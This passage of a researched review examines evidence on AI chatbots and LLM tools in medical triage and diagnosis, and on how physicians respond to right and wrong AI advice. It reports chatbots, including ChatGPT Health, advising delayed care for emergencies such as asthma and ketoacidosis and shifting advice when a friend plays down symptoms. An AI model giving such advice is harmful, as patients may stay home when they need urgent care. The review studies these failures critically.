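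The changes were larger among physicians who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and much smaller among those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. This suggests that patients passed the advice on to their physicians. If physicians had ordered more tests to protect themselves from better-informed patients, the increase should not have been concentrated among those most open to patients' views.

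If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, using it cut their chance of a prescription by 27 percentage points. That effect is surprisingly large given that most users sent only one message and read one reply (the logs contain 1,192 patient messages over 956 visits). The link may also have changed the behaviour of some patients who didn't use it, in which case the effect on each user was smaller. The comparison between patients with and without the offer doesn't depend on whether only users were affected.

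An effect of 27 points would probably have been visible in PreA's clinical notes, even with so many blanks. But PreA recommended treatments as well as tests, so it may not have shifted specialists' decisions in any one direction. The Sichuan researchers had an easier task because they knew which way their chatbot's advice tended and could look for a change in that direction in the hospital's records of physicians' prescriptions and orders.

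It isn't clear whether the Sichuan patients were better off. Overprescribing is common in Chinese hospitals, so some patients probably avoided drugs they didn't need, while others may have missed drugs that would have helped. They were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but the difference was only marginally significant. In a survey that 13% of patients answered, those with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the physician's advice. Their physicians, who had received no report from the chatbot, found them easier to talk to.

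## Online and telephone triage before the patient reaches a clinic

If a triage nurse gives Mrs Doyle too low an urgency level, she waits too long, but she is in the building and a physician will eventually see her. Advice given at home can keep a physician from seeing her. Her app's advice was to ring the out-of-hours line. If the advice had been to rest and see her own doctor later in the week, no nurse or physician would have had the chance to disagree. Only Mrs Doyle could have overridden it, by ringing anyway if she got worse.

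Mistakes of this kind are hard to count. Kaiser could compare its nurses' triage levels with what happened next because every patient had a record. Someone who stays at home on a chatbot's advice leaves no hospital record unless she goes to hospital later, and even then she may never be asked about the chatbot's advice. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, Infermedica's free public symptom checker. The site isn't attached to a health system, and its logs record what users said they intended to do, which may not be what they did.

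*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies, all of tools that follow fixed rules. Three compared the tool's advice with a nurse's or physician's triage, and one with the care patients used over the next 48 hours. Most of the evidence on LLM chatbots comes from invented cases.

### Six emergencies put to ChatGPT Health

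OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later and reported the study in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They used 30 clinical scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood results. They put each of these 60 vignettes to the chatbot under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care. According to the study log, the underlying model was gpt-5-mini thinking.

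Every message had to be given one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had chosen the correct letter beforehand, or two adjacent letters if the case was borderline.

| Emergency | Answers advising the emergency department | Answers advising a doctor within 24–48 hours |
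|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 4 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 27 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

The study's best-known result, that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies, comes from the first two rows (33 of 64 answers). The researchers added the other four emergencies on 27 January, after a reviewer questioned how few they had tested. The rate is 17% across all six emergencies and 3% when asthma is excluded. Because the rate depends heavily on which illnesses the researchers chose, none of these figures estimates how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general.

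The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was slightly raised, a sign that breathing may be about to fail. ChatGPT Health identified the raised carbon dioxide but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the case of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, the chatbot named the condition but still sometimes advised waiting a day or two. It made all five of those errors in the version with blood results, some of which were normal.

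In the least urgent cases, which called for monitoring at home, its answer was too urgent 65% of the time, rising to 95% when the message contained only symptoms and history. Sending someone with a sore throat to a doctor does much less harm than keeping someone with respiratory failure at home, but sore throats are far more common.

One borderline case, a swollen calf after a long journey, resembled Mrs Doyle's. The physicians accepted either C or D for it. Mrs Doyle is also breathless, which makes her case look more urgent, but only if she mentions both symptoms in the same message.

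### A friend who says it is nothing

Ramaswamy and colleagues also report that, in borderline cases only, the chatbot was more likely to change its answer when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). With such a remark, 32 of 240 answers differed from the chatbot's baseline answer to the same case, compared with 8 of 240 without one. The odds ratio calculated directly from those counts is about 4.5. The figure of 11.7 comes from a model that compares answers within each case, and such estimates are larger when answers change easily in some cases and hardly at all in others.

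The remark evidently influenced the chatbot, but it is much less clear that it made the advice dangerous. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their study's published peer-review file that only 21 of the 40 changed answers became less urgent. Three of all 480 answers to borderline cases fell below the lowest level of urgency the physicians considered safe. In clear-cut cases where the patient needed a doctor within two days, undertriage was less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but the difference could be due to chance.

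The researchers also tested a banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. It appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, it always appeared when the message contained no laboratory results and never when it included normal ones, which is hard to defend. Nadkarni, the senior author, makes a stronger claim in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), describing the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support this only weakly. The banner appeared in 17% of answers when the patient had a method in mind, 24% when the patient had active thoughts without a method, and 6% when the thoughts were passive. All the banners in the 24% group came from a single scenario.

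### Letters, sentences and later models

The peer reviewers doubted that people give a chatbot tidy histories and reference ranges, as the vignettes did. One noted that people in a real emergency are more likely to ring for an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. Another objected to forcing the chatbot to choose a letter, and pointed out that 960 answers do not amount to 960 separate tests when most of the variations barely affect the result. OpenAI responded, according to Pulse Today, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company keeps updating the model.

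Ramaswamy and colleagues replied to the reviewers that errors are probably more common in real use, because tidy vignettes give the model its best chance. That would follow if missing information were the only difference, but a chatbot can ask for what is missing, and the test required it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same 60 vignettes, varying the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The table covers the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes that produced the original 52%.

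| Message | Answer | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original format, with a letter | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Letting the models answer freely therefore made them look worse on these emergencies. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers argued that natural conversation corrects the models' triage, but they now say this doesn't hold in general.

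The free-text answers were better than the 50% figure implies. The models' typical advice to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two AI judges, told to score only the main recommendation, often marked this as C, because the scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". A patient who follows the whole answer will get to the right place for care, but one who takes in only "be seen today" may book an evening appointment.

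In every format, the models mostly failed to advise the emergency department when the asthma patient gave only symptoms and history. Either the models share a weakness or requiring emergency department advice (D) is too strict a standard, as a physician on Fraile Navarro's team thought. When the original format was used and the test results were included, all six models sent the asthma patient to the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16 attempts. This suggests that later models are better at recognising such cases, although the retest used only the plain version of each vignette, without a friend's remark or an obstacle to care.

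Other chatbots, some older than ChatGPT Health and some newer, did fairly well on psychiatric emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots undertriaged 5.5% of these emergencies (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In 97% of all errors, the chatbots rated the case as more urgent than it was. The undertriage rate means little without this second figure, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies. Each message also contained every relevant fact and was typically over 500 words long, which is more than most people in a crisis would write.

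None of this retests ChatGPT Health itself. According to *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.5 Instant by June 2026. OpenAI says this model performs about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations. The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions of the health product.

### What people did with a chatbot's help

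In all these tests, researchers wrote the messages. Bean, Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford instead gave members of the public medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked them what was wrong and what to do. The team randomly assigned each of the 1,298 participants to use either one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most was a search engine.

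AI chatbots given medical scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, and named a relevant condition less often than people who used a search engine, who did so in more than 40% of cases.

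Participants often didn't know which details the model needed, and gave information a little at a time. The models' replies mixed good and bad suggestions, which people struggled to tell apart, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people who gave GPT-4o the symptoms of the same bleed around the brain. One wrote of suddenly having the worst headache ever and was told to seek immediate care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and was told to rest in a dark room.

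Accuracy in naming the condition fell by 60 percentage points once people were involved, which supports Mahdi's statement to Science News that the problem was the interaction with people. That explanation is weaker for decisions about what to do. The models got those decisions wrong in 44% of cases even with a perfect account of the symptoms, and involving people lowered accuracy by only another 12 points, so a better conversation would not have made these models good at triage.

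The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may lose less. In Fraile Navarro's retest, 37% of free-text answers included at least one question for the patient. A chatbot that takes a history for a physician goes further and asks questions before the patient has to guess what matters. But real patients also have a harder task than the Oxford participants, who were given scenarios with most of the relevant facts already picked out. Mrs Doyle has to realise for herself that her coach journey is relevant.

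Ranji, a patient-safety physician at the University of California, San Francisco, concludes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that patients should not use public LLMs for triage at present. The Oxford trial supports a narrower conclusion, that these models were no better than the alternatives for deciding what to do. When clinics are closed, the alternative may be a search engine, and participants who used one did not choose better actions than those who used an LLM.

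### A chatbot that follows a flowchart

One way to make a chatbot ask the right questions is to have flowcharts determine them. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a chatbot built on 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association guide for families. The journal *Nature Health* later published the work, according to TUN's *New AI Chatbot Uses Doctor-Approved Flowcharts to Guide Self-Triage*.

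Three LLM components, or agents, share the work of triage. One reads the patient's opening sentence, age and sex and picks a flowchart. A second decides whether each reply means yes, no or neither, and moves to the next box only if the answer is clear. The third puts the questions and the final advice into friendly language. A physician can read the flowchart, see which answer led to which advice, and change a box that gives bad results.

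In tests with simulated patients, the system chose the right flowchart 84.7% of the time and handled 99.1% of replies acceptably. With a six-question flowchart, about 80% of conversations would use the right chart and contain no mistakes, assuming errors are independent. Most of the failures would come from choosing the wrong flowchart. The researchers note that the system has trouble choosing when a patient mentions related symptoms together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. Uncertainty about those symptoms is worrying, and the wrong flowchart can lead to the wrong advice even if the system handles every reply correctly.

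The tests also took the flowcharts as correct. They measured whether the software followed the rules, and no real patient used it.

Adding rules does not guarantee safer triage. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two LLM tools on 10,030 emergency department cases. The tool with added rules gave the same urgency level every time the researchers repeated a case, but it undertriaged 29.8% of patients, compared with 13.1% for the other tool. Consistent ratings can therefore still be wrong. The two tools ran partly on different models, so the added rules may not explain the difference in undertriage.

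### NHS 111 and the coroner

England's NHS 111 telephone line has used rule-based triage nationally for over a decade. The advisers who answer calls are usually not nurses or doctors. They ask questions from software called NHS Pathways, which start with signs of immediate danger and move on to milder problems. The software identifies the most serious possibility that the answers can't rule out, without trying to make a diagnosis, and recommends anything from an ambulance to care at home. Advisers can also pass the call to a clinician.

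Unlike an app that relies on typed answers, an adviser can hear a caller gasping. But advisers have less clinical training than the Dutch telephone nurses, who, using their software, rated about a third of callers with life-threatening illnesses as less urgent than they were.

The death of William Mead shows how hard it can be to separate the software's part in a mistake from the part played by people. William died of sepsis in Cornwall in December 2014, aged one, after his mother had called NHS 111. NHS England's investigation, published in 2016, found that the software was not sensitive enough to the warning signs of sepsis, and that a clinician taking the call would probably have realised he needed urgent care. It also found that GPs had missed earlier chances to save him. Several different changes might each have prevented his death, so the software can be one cause among several. Making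 the software more sensitive would also produce more false alarms, because most feverish children heard crying during a call don't have sepsis.

Coroners in England and Wales investigate deaths that are violent, unnatural or of unknown cause. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a *prevention of future deaths report* to whoever could reduce that risk, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. Some of these reports concern NHS 111 calls. They can be very good evidence of how a failure happens, because the coroner can obtain the recording and the answers the adviser entered, and identify the question at which the danger was missed.

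Coroners' reports are much weaker evidence that the software caused a death. A coroner can raise a concern about any flaw that came to light during the investigation and could kill someone else, even if it didn't contribute to this death. Even when the advice was plainly wrong, the patient might have died if an ambulance had been sent immediately, and medical evidence about the illness is needed to settle that.

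Coroners' reports also cannot show how often the triage software fails. A service with ten reports in a year could be missing one emergency in five or one in a thousand, depending on how many emergencies it handles, how many of the missed patients survive, and how many of the deaths are referred to a coroner.

Chatbots are even less likely to appear in such reports. NHS 111 keeps a record of its calls, and a family usually knows that someone rang. If a man asks a chatbot about his chest pain and then dies, the conversation may be on a locked phone that nobody thinks to check.

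## What physicians do when the advice is wrong

Once a patient reaches a physician, wrong advice from software does harm only if the physician acts on it. Hospitals rarely record how often that happens, and the PreA trial didn't measure it. Experiments with written cases can measure it because the researchers plant the errors themselves.

### Errors planted in three cases out of six

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They received recommendations from ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for every case, but could ignore them and use ordinary references. A randomly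 chosen half of the physicians received six error-free recommendations, while the rest received three that were error-free and three into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them. They gave points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The error-free group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group.

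The averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If those physicians did as well on the good half as the first group did, they scored about 62% on the cases with errors, a loss of 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice.

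Scores also varied more with the flawed advice, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7 in the other group. A uniform loss of 23 points on half of the cases would have raised the standard deviation only to about 23. The errors therefore probably ruined some answers and did not affect others, which would happen if some physicians noticed the mistake and others didn't.

The trial shows that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with right advice. It can't show whether they do worse with wrong advice than with none, because it had no group without ChatGPT. Advice that was wrong half the time helped physicians if they would have scored 65% on these cases unaided, but hurt them if they would have scored 80%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier GPT-4 trial in which unaided physicians scored 74%, but that score can't be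 used as the baseline here because the cases and physicians were different. The ChatGPT trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, since every physician had taken the course.

### Wrong information from any source

In reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who is mistakenly given another patient's blood results will also do worse, they said, and nobody would call that automation bias. Their objection is a good one, because in the veterans study two words from a triage nurse may have been enough to stop physicians from considering a lung clot.

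To separate the two readings, an experiment would have to give physicians the same wrong advice under different labels. Some would be told that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a senior colleague, and a third group would get no advice. If physicians scored 20 points lower with the wrong advice than with no advice, whichever label it carried, the wrong information would explain the whole loss. If they scored 20 points lower with the ChatGPT label but only 10 points lower with the colleague label, that would show that physicians are more easily misled by software. The experiment would also need to test correct advice under both labels, because physicians who trust software more should also gain more from it when it is right.

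Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, came close to this design. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about as much under either label.

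The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no less likely to follow it when it was wrong. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they trust a tool may therefore learn little about whether they will follow it.

That result supports the reply, with some reservations. Gaube and colleagues also had no group without advice. They describe 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians as susceptible because these participants misread both X-rays that came with wrong advice, but some of them would have misread the X-rays anyway. In a later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians were more accurate when they believed it came from an AI. So the source can matter, perhaps because these physicians never saw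 the supposed AI make a mistake.

The advice in *Do as AI say* also didn't come from a chatbot that writes several confident paragraphs. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the worry that fluent language conveys more certainty than the answer deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly. To test it, researchers would have to vary the style of the advice as well as the label.

Even if the reply is entirely right, a hospital has more reason to worry about software than about a mistaken colleague. The colleague misleads only the few people who ask him, while a model that errs on a certain kind of case gives the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses it.

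### Warnings and traffic lights

The Pakistani team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Qazi and colleagues showed 72 physicians with AI training six cases and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for them, three of which contained planted errors. This time both groups saw the errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Three LLMs from different families rated each recommendation, and the physicians saw the average.

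Physicians who saw the warnings scored an average of 7.6 points higher across all six cases (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial's abstract doesn't report the cases with right and wrong advice separately. The warnings may have raised scores by about 15 points where the advice was wrong and changed nothing where it was right. They may also have raised scores by 20 points where the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 where it was right, because seeing a red light made physicians suspicious of correct advice too. Both patterns give the same average. Either would be a net benefit in these six cases, but the second would lower scores overall with a tool that is right 95% of the time, because physicians would lose 5 points on 95 of every 100 cases and gain 20 on the other five.

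Planted errors should also be the easiest for this traffic light to catch. If a researcher changes ChatGPT's answer to a wrong one, there is no particular reason for three other models to make the same mistake. But different models often make the same errors on their own. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models from three companies the asthma patient's symptoms without test results, nearly all the answers recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. A panel of such models might have given that advice a green light.

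The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped. The lights seem more likely to have helped, because only they could point a physician to the three recommendations to doubt.

### A list of ten diagnoses

Researchers in Japan had tested wrong advice from a pre-visit interview five years earlier, before chatbots like PreA existed. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) used 16 histories that an automated system had taken from real patients, all of whom were admitted to hospital within a day. Twenty-two physicians read the histories and had two minutes per case to list up to three diagnoses. Half of them also saw the system's ten suggested diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the system's list contained the correct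 diagnosis in exactly eight of the 16.

| Share of answers that included the right diagnosis | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| Eight cases where the list was right | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Eight cases where the list was wrong | 30.7% | 38.6% |

(The last two figures in the right-hand column don't quite average to the first, because the published counts are out by one answer.)

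The list seems to have helped physicians when it was right and hindered them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With 11 physicians in each group, the overall effect could have been between a loss of 10 points and a gain of 12. Unlike the trial in Pakistan, this one had a group that did not get the advice being tested, so its figures can at least suggest the effect of wrong advice.

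The group without the list also shows that counting agreement as deference is misleading. In a second analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada and colleagues found that 70.2% of the diagnoses written by physicians with the list were on it, compared with 55.1% of those written by physicians who had never seen it. The list therefore accounts for about 15 percentage points of the agreement, and the rest is what physicians and the software would both suggest for a patient with those symptoms. The difference was about as large when the list was wrong.

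Senior physicians and those who said they didn't trust the system followed the list less. Interns wrote down only wrong suggestions from the list in 25% of their answers, compared with 9.4% for attending physicians. Experience gives only partial protection. In the mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion* discusses, a wrong suggestion cut inexperienced readers' accuracy from 80% to 20% and very experienced readers' accuracy from 82% to 46%.

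### Explanations that showed the fault

If a tool displayed its reasons, a physician might be able to spot the bad ones. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from an ordinary model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

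Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Some of the biased model's explanations highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Bone density has nothing to do with why a patient can't breathe, so clinicians should have been able to tell that the model was biased. Those who saw explanations did 2.3 points better with the biased model than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

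One reason may be that they weren't looking for the fault. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A coloured patch on an X-ray is also hard to dispute, because it shows where the model found something but not why that should mean pneumonia. A written reason such as "heart failure, because of her medical history" at least gives the physician a claim to check. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this type of explanation than against explanations in general.

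### When deferring helps

In the experiments with planted errors, researchers made the advice wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, which makes deference look like a failing. In an editorial on the Jabbour study, quoted by AuntMinnie, Khera and colleagues point out that the same automation bias may benefit patients where the model performs well.

How well it has to perform depends on what physicians do with it. Let *b* be physicians' accuracy without advice, *r* their accuracy when the advice is right and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. If the advice is right with probability *q*, their average accuracy with it is *qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*. This is higher than *b* when

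*q* > (*b* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

With the invented figures *b* = 0.75, *r* = 0.88 and *w* = 0.55, wrong advice lowers physicians' accuracy by 20 percentage points and right advice raises it by 13. The break-even value is 0.20/0.33, or about 0.61, so physicians who behave like this do better with the tool if it is right in more than about 61% of cases. The table gives their accuracy with tools of different quality, and each tool's accuracy if nobody reviewed its answers.

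| How often the tool is right | Physician alone | Physician with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 72% | 50% |
| 61% | 75% | 75% | 61% |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| 82% | 75% | 82% | 82% |
| 92% | 75% | 85% | 92% |

A tool can improve physicians' accuracy even if it is less accurate than they are. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, the physicians' accuracy would rise from 75% to 78%, because they reject a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

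The formula assumes that the cases the tool gets right and those it gets wrong are equally hard for physicians. In Harada's trial, however, physicians without the list were right in 73% of the cases where the list was right and only 39% of those where it was wrong. When a tool fails mostly on hard cases, its errors do less harm than the formula suggests, because physicians would have missed many of those diagnoses anyway. Harada's results give a break-even value of 0.48 with a single figure for *b*, but roughly 0.41 when each set of cases is compared with its own unaided score. A tool that fails on cases physicians find easy would have to be right more often than the formula indicates.

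The requirement is much stricter on Jabbour's figures. Suppose a hospital's model behaved like the ordinary one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. Without explanations, clinicians would break even only if it behaved normally in about 80% of cases, since they lost 11.3 points with the biased model and gained only 2.9 with the ordinary one. With explanations the requirement drops to about 67%, although the estimates behind it are imprecise. Harada and colleagues mention earlier research in which automation less than 70% reliable could make performance worse than having none. The break-even value will vary between tools, because it depends on how readily users accept good advice and reject bad advice.

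Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. If the errors that wrong advice causes do twice as much harm as those that right advice prevents, the break-even value in the invented example rises from 0.61 to about 0.75. Average accuracy can hide patients for whom deferring is a bad idea. A tool that is right about 90% of breathless patients might be right about only half of those who have both heart failure and a sore calf. Mrs Doyle's physician would do well to follow the tool in general but ignore it in Mrs Doyle's case. To do that, the physician would have to know about the calf and about the tool's record with such patients.

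The missing group in the Pakistani trial matters for the same reason. The results allow rough estimates of *r* and *w*, but without *b* nobody can calculate how reliable ChatGPT would have to be for those physicians to benefit from it.

### A model reading the triage notes

A study from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center provides estimates of *q* and *b* for real emergency patients. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians the records of 76 patients at the Boston hospital and asked for up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who or what had written them, and in most cases said they couldn't tell.

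| Right or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. That is striking for a 2024 model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

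The comparison is narrow. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), both physicians were internists, who don't normally diagnose patients from a triage note. They saw only text, so they couldn't notice if a patient was grey and sweating. The researchers selected only patients who were later admitted to a medical ward or intensive care, so the results provide little evidence about the many who go home. The triage record also contained the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. The model and the physicians were therefore partly judging the nurse's guess, and a model that tended to repeat it would have scored well whenever the nurse was right.

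Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency departments have to decide how urgent a patient's case is and where to send her before they need a precise diagnosis. A list with a lung clot in fourth place would count as correct for Mrs Doyle, but staff might still leave her in the waiting room.

Nobody treating these patients saw the model's lists, so the study gives no estimate of *r* or *w*. At triage, the model's lists omitted the right diagnosis for 25 patients, about a third of the total. Whether its advice would have helped depends on what an emergency physician would have done with those lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Xing, of the University of Sheffield, objects that the study doesn't analyse where the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among older patients,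 people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. A physician who knew that could defer to the model for other patients and be more careful with these groups.

### Whether the physician should review the answer at all

In the last row of the invented table, the tool does better alone than with a physician. It gets 92 of every 100 cases right, but the physician goes wrong in about 11 of those despite its correct advice. She corrects about four of the eight it gets wrong. Her review therefore results in seven fewer correct diagnoses, although she does much better with the tool than without it. With these figures, review reduces accuracy when the tool is right more than 82% of the time.

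Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla make this argument about medicine in general in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article published in *JAMA* in August 2026. They contend that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians working with or without AI in taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect that people who step in to correct the AI will more often make its results worse.

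*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments as the main support for letting AI work alone. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. Proponents also cite the earlier GPT-4 trial, in which the model alone scored 92%, well above the physicians using it. But those physicians did no worse than the ones without it. The loss appears only in comparison with letting the model work alone, so a hospital that isn't prepared to do that has no reason, on this evidence, to take the tool away.

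The size of that loss is also uncertain, because the trial had only six cases. When Brodeur and colleagues tested a newer model on the same cases, it scored 97%, but the confidence interval for its lead over physicians with GPT-4 ran from −2 to 39 points. On a separate set of five cases about treatment decisions, GPT-4 scored 42%, physicians using it scored 41% and physicians without it scored 34%. Xing suspects that the physicians using GPT-4 deferred to it, which would mean that deferring raised their scores.

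Nearly all the evidence in the *JAMA* article comes from written or simulated cases, as epocrates notes, and two of its four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care. Neither point refutes the article's argument. The models it cites are already out of date and probably perform worse than current ones. But written cases give a model an important advantage, because someone has usually gathered the relevant facts and left out the rest. In the Oxford trial, much of the models' accuracy disappeared when members of the public had to supply the facts themselves.

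The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but that doesn't answer the claim about accuracy. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects more convincingly that doing individual tasks well need not make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM-based tool improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The clinicians used the AI as an assistant, so the trial didn't test AI alone, but it does show why a higher score on written cases doesn't settle the matter.

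A hospital can also have physicians review only some of the model's answers. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was more accurate on the easier X-rays and physicians were more accurate on the difficult ones. Having the model read every X-ray first and sending physicians the ones it was unsure about gave better results than either achieved alone. Physicians then use their judgement where it is most likely to help and cannot introduce errors into the easy cases. But the arrangement depends on the model's uncertainty being a good guide to its errors, because no physician sees an X-ray that the model gets wrong with confidence.

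## Advice given before or after the physician's own assessment

A hospital that wants physicians to review a tool's advice also has to decide when to show it to them. A physician who reads the advice first may give it too much weight, as may have happened with the triage notes that mentioned heart failure. If she sees it only after settling on a diagnosis, she can compare it with her own opinion, but she may be unwilling to change her mind.

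### Seventy physicians and six cases

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians, nearly all internists, to see an LLM's opinion either before or after giving their own. The LLM was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its answer with the physician's and criticise both. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

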